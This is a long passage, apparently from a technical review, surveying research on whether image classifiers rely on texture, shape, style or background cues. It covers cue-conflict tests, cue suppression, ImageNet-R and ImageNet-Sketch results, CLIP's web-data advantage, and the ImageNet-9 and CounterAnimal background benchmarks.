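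Mummadi and colleagues also found that the standard network already contained features it hardly used. They kept its filters fixed and retrained only the parameters that rescale the signals in its normalisation layers. Retraining these on pictures with Gaussian blur raised accuracy on such pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%, and retraining them on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The cue-conflict test therefore measures which features decide the answer, so a network with a low shape bias may still have learned a good deal about shape.

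### Shape bias in 48 versions of ResNet-50

Results from a single training method can be misleading, so Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50. All had the same design and used no outside data. They differed only in training, which included augmentation, adversarial training, stylised pictures and newer training recipes. The researchers checked whether the networks with a higher shape bias also did better on four groups of tests: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually hard photographs, drawings and other renditions, and adversarial attacks.

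The only consistent pattern was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias did better only on drawings and other renditions, which lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained networks, performance rose and then fell as shape bias increased. On renditions and adversarial attacks, the best of these networks had a shape bias of about 0.5.

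Across individual networks, shape bias is only loosely related to accuracy on ImageNet-C. The standard network had a shape bias of 0.21 and classified 41.1% of the corrupted images correctly. A newer training recipe lowered shape bias to 0.17 but raised accuracy to 50.0%. With another augmentation, the version designed to increase shape bias reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for the version designed to increase texture bias, but a third version designed to favour neither cue reached 48.3%.

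Gavrikov and Keuper also tested networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. Only networks with a strong texture bias made notable progress. The best of them got 16.7% right with a shape bias of 0.17, while the network trained only on stylised pictures got 2.4%. Researchers usually attribute failures on ImageNet-A to spurious cues, but relying less on texture did not stop networks from using whatever cues mislead them on these photographs.

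Networks that could classify some pictures from high spatial frequencies alone, which carry fine detail, tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks, although the benefit levelled off. Even the best of them recognised only about 9% of pictures this way. This result was also unexpected, because if networks usually became robust by ignoring fine detail, those better at using it should do worse.

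These are all correlations across 48 networks, and Gavrikov and Keuper stress that they can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. A bias that does not predict robustness on its own might still help in combination with others. But the results count against using shape bias as a proxy for robustness, or a good ImageNet-C score as a sign that a network relies on shape.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

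Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the assumption, shared by the studies so far, that the cue-conflict test is a sound measure of what networks use. They argue that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network follows when they disagree, and that this may simply be the more conspicuous one. The choice does not show how much accuracy the network would lose on a normal picture without that cue. They also raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues built the test.

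One problem is that style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so a boat painted in a chair texture contains recognisable parts of chairs. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples, using white lines to trace the structure that was carried over. The problem starts with the choice of textures, because a crowd of bottles used as a texture contains the shapes of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this in their definitions, but they still counted a network as using texture if it answered "bottle" to such a picture.

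Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer puts the texture everywhere, including the background, while the shape appears only once, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture receives far more for the texture class. An early control experiment supports this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced, although those pictures were harder to interpret.

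The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and choose the texture, and people still showed a substantial shape bias. But that control used the same response screen, so it doesn't show whether the icons had an effect. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their task was different.

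### Removing one cue at a time

They instead weaken one cue in ordinary pictures and measure how much accuracy drops. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffle the tiles. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, which they call global shape. A six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel, which they call local shape. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but keeps strong edges. To suppress colour, they convert the pictures to greyscale.

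They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from a similar set of 16 everyday categories. Each person saw only one of the five versions of each picture, for a fifth of a second, and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy with a cue suppressed as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. It leaves out two networks closely related to others in the list. The older and newer ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the older one was trained with only basic augmentation and the newer one with a modern training recipe.

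| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
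| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when the shuffled tiles disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape and had no inherent bias towards texture. The newer ResNet-50 kept 62% with the shuffled tiles, so they attribute much of the older network's weakness to its training rather than its architecture. People and CLIP both kept 76%.

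If they are right, the older networks relied mainly on a core feature, because a cow's head or a car's wheel is part of the object. An inessential cue would then explain less of the networks' poor performance on ImageNet-C than the texture account suggests. That would fit ResNet-50's particularly large losses on frosted-glass blur and elastic transformation, which also displace small contours.

However, the experiment suppressed shape more strongly than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, on a scale where the original picture scores 1. At nearly the same setting as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the six-by-six shuffle left a shape score of only 0.18. The greater damage to shape may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%.

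Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. In a control experiment, the researchers laid the seams of a shuffled picture over the original without moving any tiles. With an eight-by-eight grid, the seams alone reduced the older ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and shuffling reduced it to 7%. The newer ResNet-50 fell to 55% with the seams and 34% with shuffling, so the seams could account for most of its loss. The seams also interrupt real contours slightly, so the effects of added edges and broken contours are hard to separate completely.

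Suppressing texture reduced accuracy by about 2% for people and about 20% for the older ResNet-50, which lost slightly less when global shape was disrupted. The table therefore does not show that older networks used texture as people do. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture evidently matters more when a network has to distinguish similar breeds of dog than when it only has to recognise a dog.

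The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is also partly about terminology. Both groups found that older networks depend heavily on small regions and less on the overall outline. Geirhos and colleagues counted much of what those regions contain as texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours within them as local shape. This difference matters for the 2018 claim because a network that recognises a cat by its eye uses a core feature, while one that recognises it by its fur may not.

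Burgert and colleagues list several limitations themselves:

- Shape, texture and colour depend on one another, and the definitions used here follow from the chosen transformations. Each transformation weakens a cue without removing it completely.
- Shuffling and filtering may introduce artefacts that affect networks for other reasons.
- Some pretrained networks may have practised on similar damage, since augmentations that cut out parts of a picture resemble shuffled tiles.
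- People saw the pictures only briefly and chose from a small set of categories, which may not reflect how they normally see.

The possibility of practice is particularly important for the newer ResNet-50, because its training included erasing random rectangles and pasting pieces of one picture into another. Both create abrupt seams. Its rise from 28% to 62% could therefore come from better use of the object, familiarity with seams, or both. The same ambiguity arises when models trained on distorted images are tested on ImageNet-C.

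CLIP's close match with people also has more than one possible explanation. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions directs a model towards the meaning of a picture. But DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without captions, kept 73% under the same test, only about three points less than CLIP. CLIP's advantage could also come from the amount of data, since it learned from 400 million captioned pictures.

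### Tasks in which texture or colour belongs to the class

Burgert and colleagues then applied the same method to five medical datasets, including images of blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and to five datasets of satellite and aerial images. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each dataset with the same basic augmentations, so differences in reliance should mostly reflect the data and the task.

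Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, with the exception of the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Suppressing texture reduced accuracy on images of tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on images of retinas and skin lesions. For satellite images, suppressing texture greatly reduced accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also reduced it noticeably. Disrupting shape reduced accuracy less in both fields than it did on everyday photographs.

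According to the researchers, the satellite results arise because texture-like patterns define many of the classes. Seen from above, farmland and residential areas lack a characteristic outline like a cat's. Without their patterns of furrows or roofs, little is left to make them farmland or housing. Texture is a core feature here by the definition used for the cow and the pasture, because a scene that lost it would no longer belong to its class. Training a network to ignore texture in this task would remove information it needs.

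The same can happen within ImageNet. Scrambling local shape did unusually little harm to the recognition of some classes, including zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but they also do much to distinguish it from a horse. The right label for a zebra without stripes is therefore less obvious than for a cat with an elephant's skin, which is still a cat.

However, a loss of accuracy when a cue is suppressed does not by itself show that the cue is core. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the pictures of a disease, and its microscope gives them a slightly pinker tint. If a network used the tint, its accuracy would fall sharply on grey pictures, just as it would if colour were a real sign of the disease. Someone who knows the disease has to say which colours are real signs of it, and pictures from another hospital can show whether the link between tint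 and disease holds there.

Reliance on a cue can also change while the task stays the same. When Burgert and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet instead of training from scratch, the satellite classifiers degraded up to 20% less when texture or colour was lost, and somewhat more when shape was lost. The networks trained from scratch had therefore used more texture and colour than the task required. Gavrikov and Keuper warn against applying findings about shape bias to tasks such as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, where it is not clear that shape should matter most.

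The 2018 phrase "inessential to the object's class" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the classes. This also limits what a corruption benchmark can test, because blur that removes an inessential cue from a photograph of a cat may remove the core feature from a satellite picture of a field. A network that relied on no spurious cues would then fail because the blur had removed the evidence it needed.

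## Icons-50, ImageNet-R and known objects in a new style

Corruptions damage core features and inessential cues together. A change of style comes closer to separating them, because a crayon drawing of a cow keeps the cow's shape but loses the texture and lighting of a photograph. In 2018, Hendrycks and Dietterich used the term "surface variation" for changes that alter an object's superficial appearance but preserve the fundamental structure of its class. They built Icons-50, the dataset they later dropped, to measure how well networks cope with such changes.

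Icons-50 contains 10,000 icons in 50 classes, such as drinks, birds, airplanes and umbrellas. The icons come from Apple, Samsung, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies, each with its own style. Microsoft's icons are flat with thick black outlines, while Apple's look more realistic.

### Icons from an unfamiliar company

Hendrycks and Dietterich trained three small networks on all the icons except Microsoft's and tested them on Microsoft's. As a control, they held out one version of icons that exist in several, such as the football that Google redrew for different Android releases. In a third test, they held out 50 subtypes, such as the ducks in the bird class, and checked whether the networks still chose the broad class. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

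| Network | Microsoft's icons held out | One version held out | Subtypes held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 58.3 | 97.2 | 57.5 |
| DenseNet | 48.5 | 97.3 | 58.7 |
| ResNeXt | 51.8 | 98.0 | 60.0 |
| ResNeXt with Shake-Shake | 76.0 | – | 63.6 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the control that the networks had enough training data and that the new style caused the failure. But the control is an easy test, because two versions of Google's football may look almost the same.

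This failure differs from the cow-and-pasture example because each class contains icons in several styles, so a network cannot guess the class from the style. The networks more likely recognised a drink partly by shading or colours that the other companies' icons share and Microsoft's icons lack. These cues are inessential, but some of the lost accuracy may instead come from companies drawing the same object in different shapes.

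DenseNet and ResNeXt did worse than ResNet on the new style, although networks of those designs had beaten ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. This is evidence against using a corruption score as a general measure of how much a network relies on inessential cues. The evidence is weak because the Icons-50 networks were smaller versions and only one style was missing from their training. Hendrycks and Dietterich also shrank the icons to 32 by 32 pixels, and warn that corruption tests on such small images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

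Their style-transfer test avoids the problem of image size. They repainted ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths and scored the results like a corruption. ResNet-50's Corruption Error on the repainted photographs was 92, higher than its mCE of 76.7 and its score on any of the 15 corruption types. The strongest repainting removes some of the picture's content as well as changing its surface.

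Two methods improved accuracy on Microsoft's icons. Shake-Shake regularisation raised it by 24 points. It gives the parallel branches of a ResNeXt random weights during training, so that the network learns to handle unusual internal signals. Hendrycks and Dietterich could not check whether it also helped against corruption, because graphics cards of the time lacked the memory to try it on full-size images. The other method was an MSDNet, a relative of DenseNet that processes the picture at several scales at once. It got 65.1% of the icons right, almost 17 points more than DenseNet. On ImageNet-C, an MSDNet had an mCE of 73.6 and DenseNet-121 had 73.4, so two designs with practically equal corruption scores can differ greatly in accuracy on a new style.

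### New subtypes of a known class

Shake-Shake added only 3.6 points on the held-out subtypes, and MSDNet was within a percentage point of DenseNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore regard robustness to new subtypes as a separate ability. They found a similar weakness on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subtypes each. When they held out one to four subtypes from every class, the network misclassified the broad class of 59.7% of pictures of the held-out subtypes and 13.2% of pictures of the familiar ones.

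These results are weaker evidence about inessential cues than the results on style. A duck differs from a sparrow in the shape of its bill and feet as well as in colour. A network that fails on ducks may have relied on inessential cues, or it may have learned the form of the other birds correctly without learning what all birds have in common.

### Drawings of ImageNet classes

Icons-50 has different classes from ImageNet, so it cannot test an ordinary ImageNet classifier. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 black-and-white pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can test one. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removed wrong results by hand. Where fewer than 50 pictures remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

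AlexNet classified only 12.0% of the sketches correctly. Wang and colleagues tried to raise this by making the network depend less on small patches. They attached a side classifier that predicts the class from each location in an early layer, and trained the network to make those predictions fail while still classifying the whole picture. Accuracy rose to 13.1%, but the predictions changed more than this small gain suggests. The new network got 1,617 sketches right that AlexNet had got wrong, and got 1,098 wrong that AlexNet had got right. For example, it correctly classified an Afghan hound that AlexNet had labelled a mop, probably because of its fur, but it mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles.

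*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, where the R stands for renditions. It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures, embroideries and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers collected most of them from Flickr with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers selected the correct images, and graduate students checked the selection. ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two tests overlap. The makers of ImageNet had asked for photographs only, so renditions are a change of style for a network trained on it.

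A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. The next table shows how much other training methods helped the same network. For comparison, the last column repeats the gains in percentage points that Mintun and colleagues measured on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error on photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ImageNet-C |
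|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | – | – |
| Stylised images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 10.7 | 17.1 |

All four methods helped on both tests. This supports the looser version of the diagnosis, that networks with better corruption scores tend to rely less on inessential cues. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gains on renditions to weaker reliance on natural textures. The results from training on stylised images fit this explanation best, since it helped about as much with renditions as with corruptions, while training with speckle noise reduced the error on renditions by only 1.8 points. However, as with Stylized-ImageNet, the variety of the training pictures could also explain the gains.

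The gains did not extend to every kind of shift. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of storefronts in North America. The error roughly doubled on storefronts in France, whichever training method they tried.

More photographs hardly helped models recognize renditions. Pretraining ResNet-50 on a larger ImageNet collection, with about ten times as many labelled pictures, lowered its error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 percentage points. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures could help, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not count this as evidence that more data helps, because Instagram contains renditions.

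### CLIP's scores on drawings

The same objection applies to CLIP, which also learned from web images. CLIP can classify a picture without any training on ImageNet by comparing it with a short caption for each class. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. A small version gets 63.4% of ImageNet's validation photographs right, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. But it gets 69.2% of ImageNet-R right, compared with about 36% for ResNet-50. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), networks trained only on ImageNet typically lose more than half their accuracy on shifted test sets of this kind.

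CLIP's advantage seems to come mainly from the web images it was trained on, not from learning from captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned subset of ImageNet. The two kinds of model were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than the original CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard networks was generally limited to natural shifts, meaning test sets of real pictures such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

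Both test sets come from the web, so CLIP may have trained on the same pictures or very similar ones. If it recognises a drawing of a dog, it may have learned the form of a dog well enough to recognise it in any style, or it may simply have seen many drawings of dogs. Overlap with web data causes the same difficulty for ImageNet-C.

### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing similar pictures from LAION and training CLIP again. They measured the similarity of two pictures by how closely their representations in a trained CLIP model point in the same direction, which reflects both content and style. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.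 CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had nothing close to them in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

To make the comparison with ImageNet fair, the researchers removed a LAION picture \(x\) if, for any test picture \(t\),

\[
s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z),
\]

where \(z\) runs over ImageNet's training pictures. If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, for example, every LAION picture with a higher similarity to that sketch has to go. They then added ImageNet's own training pictures, so the new training set was exactly as close to each test picture as ImageNet is. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models, all of the same design. The first row is the model trained before any such removal, on a version of LAION without duplicates plus ImageNet, about 201 million pictures in all.

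| Pictures removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million too close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million too close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The losses are small compared with CLIP's lead. A network trained on ImageNet with 68.3% accuracy on photographs should get about 14% of the sketches right, based on the usual relation between the two scores. The retrained CLIP got 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images closely resembling the test pictures explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and that the size and variety of its training data led it to learn more general features.

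They also pointed out that removing a close match to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals and objects in the training set, so the experiment did not test CLIP on a style it had never seen. That would have required removing the whole style, and in 2023 they doubted that anyone could clearly define which images belonged to it. For instance, it was uncertain whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

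### Removing a whole style

A year later, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A natural picture keeps the fine texture of the object, while a rendition has flat or simplified textures. They used these labels to train classifiers for the rest of LAION and kept only the pictures that could be sorted with about 98% precision, which left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. The 2023 experiment had removed test-like pictures from its set, but with the classifiers they found at least 11 million renditions still in it.

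They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. They had first cleaned the test sets, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
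| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP recognised photographs as well as before but lost more than half its accuracy on renditions. The natural set also lacks ambiguous pictures, such as collages of photographs and drawings, so the missing renditions might not explain the whole difference from the random sample. The last two rows address this objection, since replacing some natural pictures with clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy. However, the experiment did not control which objects appear in each set. If people draw some objects more often than they photograph them, removing the drawings also removes examples of those objects.

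CLIP still learned something from photographs that helped it recognize renditions. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing, which would give less than 1% on these tests. In a further experiment, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs.

### Familiar styles and new ones

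The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because they concern different kinds of exposure. CLIP still performs well without training on pictures that closely resemble the test drawings, as long as it trains on other drawings. It loses most of its advantage when it has trained on almost no drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore revised their earlier view and attributed much of CLIP's performance on renditions to the renditions in its training data.

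For the 2018 claim, a high score on ImageNet-R is therefore good evidence that a network doesn't depend on photographic texture only if the network has not trained on renditions. The older ImageNet-trained networks meet that condition fairly well. At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures are renditions, but when Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNets on natural ImageNet pictures alone, accuracy hardly changed. A web-trained model with a high score may have learned to recognise dogs by the same features of their form in both photographs and drawings. Or it may have learned to recognise photographed dogs by their fur and drawn dogs by their outlines, in which case it would still depend on texture whenever a picture has any.

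The score cannot distinguish these possibilities. To tell them apart, one could train a model on photographs of every class but drawings of only half the classes, then test it on drawings of the other half. A model with a single description of each object should do well on this test. The 2023 experiment came close to this, but it removed drawings by similarity to the test pictures rather than by class, so some drawings of the tested objects could remain in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can combine what it learns from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats to recognise a sketch of a dog.

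Their retrained models were small, and LAION-2B has about 35 times as many images as their largest set of natural pictures. They expect the result to hold for larger collections because the loss on renditions stayed about the same as they increased the training set from 4 to 57 million pictures. The set of 57 million natural pictures was more than 40 times the size of ImageNet, so a moderate increase in photographs alone is unlikely to teach a network to ignore photographic texture.

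## ImageNet-9, CounterAnimal and reliance on the background

A crayon drawing of a cow loses the texture of the coat but can keep the pasture, and every corrupted image in ImageNet-C also keeps its background. To test whether a network relies on the background, researchers have to change it and keep the animal the same. Some cut objects out and paste them onto other scenes, while others collect photographs of the same species in different places.

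### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They kept only photographs in which ImageNet's annotations mark exactly one object with a box, and used a program to trace the object's outline. They removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, leaving 450 test pictures per class.

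They then made several versions of each picture. One shows only the background, with a repeated strip of the surrounding scenery in place of the object. In others, the object stands on a background from a different photograph. The main measure is the gap in accuracy between two of these versions:

\[
\text{background gap} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}
\]

Here \(A_{\text{same}}\) is the accuracy when the new background comes from another picture of the same class, such as a bird pasted in front of a tree from another bird picture. \(A_{\text{random}}\) is the accuracy when the background comes from a randomly chosen class. Both versions contain a pasted object, so the gap between the two excludes most of the accuracy lost to pasting itself. Pasting lowers accuracy considerably, with ResNet-50 falling from 96.2% on the original pictures to 82.3% when the object had a new background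 of the same class.

The table lists results for five networks trained on ImageNet, in order of their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The first is MobileNetV3 and the third is ResNet-50. Guessing among nine classes would give an accuracy of 11.1%.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
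| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

All five networks did worse when the background no longer matched the object. The more accurate networks generally recognised more pictures from the background alone but lost less accuracy when the background was wrong, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that better networks exploit backgrounds more fully and are also more robust to changes in them. This gives some support to the looser version of the diagnosis, that better networks depend less on inessential cues, but Xiao and colleagues compared this loss with accuracy on clean photographs, not with ImageNet-C scores.

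Networks trained on the nine broad classes relied on backgrounds much more. They classified 42% to 46% of the background-only pictures correctly, and their gaps ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points. ResNet-50 had a gap of 14.3 points after this training, compared with 6.0 after ordinary ImageNet training. Part of the difference may come from ImageNet's finer classes, because telling 116 breeds of dog apart forces a network to rely on the dog. But dividing the same photographs into 144 classes instead of nine narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more photographs hardly changed it. The researchers could not explain the rest of the difference.

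They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network trained on the nine classes predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, and a long enough search will find even rare failures. For example, if there were 2,000 candidate backgrounds, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing this error, at least one would cause it for 86% of objects. But not all the actual failures were this rare, because a single insect background could make ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

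A network with standard training also classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly in their original form but failed once the object had a random background. Pasting alone lowers accuracy, so the share that depended on the original background is probably smaller. Xiao and colleagues reduced this dependence by training on objects with random backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the final layer also reduces it, with little loss of accuracy on the original pictures.

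### Ranking photographs by their spurious cues

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds makes unnatural images, and researchers must choose in advance which cue to test. *Spuriosity Rankings* avoids both problems by finding cues that a trained network has learned, then ranking ordinary photographs by how strongly each cue appears in them. It extends Singla and Feizi's work from 232 ImageNet classes to all 1,000.

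The researchers used an adversarially trained network because its internal units are easier for people to interpret. For each class, they selected the five units near the output that contributed most to the class's score. As in the earlier study, people then judged whether each unit responded to the object (core) or to something else (spurious). Of the 5,000 pairs of class and unit, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. Examples include units that respond to rippling water for otters and to human hands for rhinoceros beetles. The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a unit that responds to flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

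To rank the pictures of a class \(c\), the researchers computed a score for each picture \(x\):

\[
\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}
\]

\(S(c)\) is the set of spurious units for the class, \(r_i(x)\) is how strongly unit \(i\) responds to the picture, and \(\mu_{ic}\) and \(\sigma_{ic}\) are the mean and standard deviation of that response over the class. If a class has two spurious units, and an otter picture activates one 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other 0.5 above, the picture's score is 1.0. Pictures of otters in open water rank near the top, and pictures of otters on land rank near the bottom. The difference between a network's accuracy on the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pictures measures its bias.

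All 89 models tested did worse on the low-ranked pictures overall, and the classes with large differences tended to be the same across models. The researchers concluded that a model's bias depends far more on its training data than on how it is trained.

The conclusion is plausible, but the models may agree for another reason. Otters on land may also be smaller in the frame or partly hidden, which would make them harder for every model to recognize, whether or not it used the water. In some classes the difference was reversed. The researchers attribute these cases to cues more strongly linked to another class, and found that many of the high-ranked pictures were mislabelled or contained several objects.

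*Spurious Features Everywhere* also traced the problem mainly to the training set. It found that training on the larger ImageNet collection reduced the dependence, although classes such as flagpole and bookshop remained strongly affected.

Networks trained on the same photographs can differ considerably in how much they rely on a particular cue. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes a test that added noise only to a background cue in pictures of loggerhead turtles. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 74 percentage points and EfficientNet-B7's by 35. CLIP's fell by 54, so it still relied on the cue despite being trained on web data. Some of this variation may reflect how well each network handles noise in general.

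### Animals in common and uncommon places

CLIP's results on drawings and other shifted test sets had suggested that web-trained models might depend less on spurious cues in general, but early evidence on backgrounds was less encouraging. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, in pictures of birds with changed backgrounds, CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. Its accuracy on landbirds fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

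In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual test sets make CLIP look more robust than it is because they were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They built CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They collected recent photographs of many ImageNet animals, 300 to 800 of each, from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear pictures and labelled the rest by background, such as snow, water, grass or sky.

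Next they ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept a class if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Within each class, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. This left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs in 45 classes. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

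The next table shows how many points CLIP models lost from the easy to the hard group. Each row is a vision transformer size, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. DataComp and DFN are web collections that researchers filtered more strictly.

| Network | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.2 | 24.2 | 23.5 | 22.2 | – |
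| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Larger models lost less. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the loss fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest. Not all of the improvement down the table comes from model size, though, because ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ mainly in patch size. Better-filtered data also helped, but moving from LAION-400M to the larger LAION-2B made little difference for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

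ImageNet networks lost 15.5 points with ViT-B/32 and 10.0 with ViT-B/16, less than CLIP models of the same design. *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, an earlier presentation of the work, concluded from such results that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP.

Part of CLIP's disadvantage comes from its lower overall accuracy. When a CLIP model and an ImageNet model have similar accuracy on the easy group, their drops on the hard group are closer. CLIP's ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp fell from 89.3% to 79.9%, while ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet, fell from 89.1% to 81.5%. The ImageNet models had also trained on labelled photographs of exactly these classes, whereas CLIP had to match the pictures to class names.

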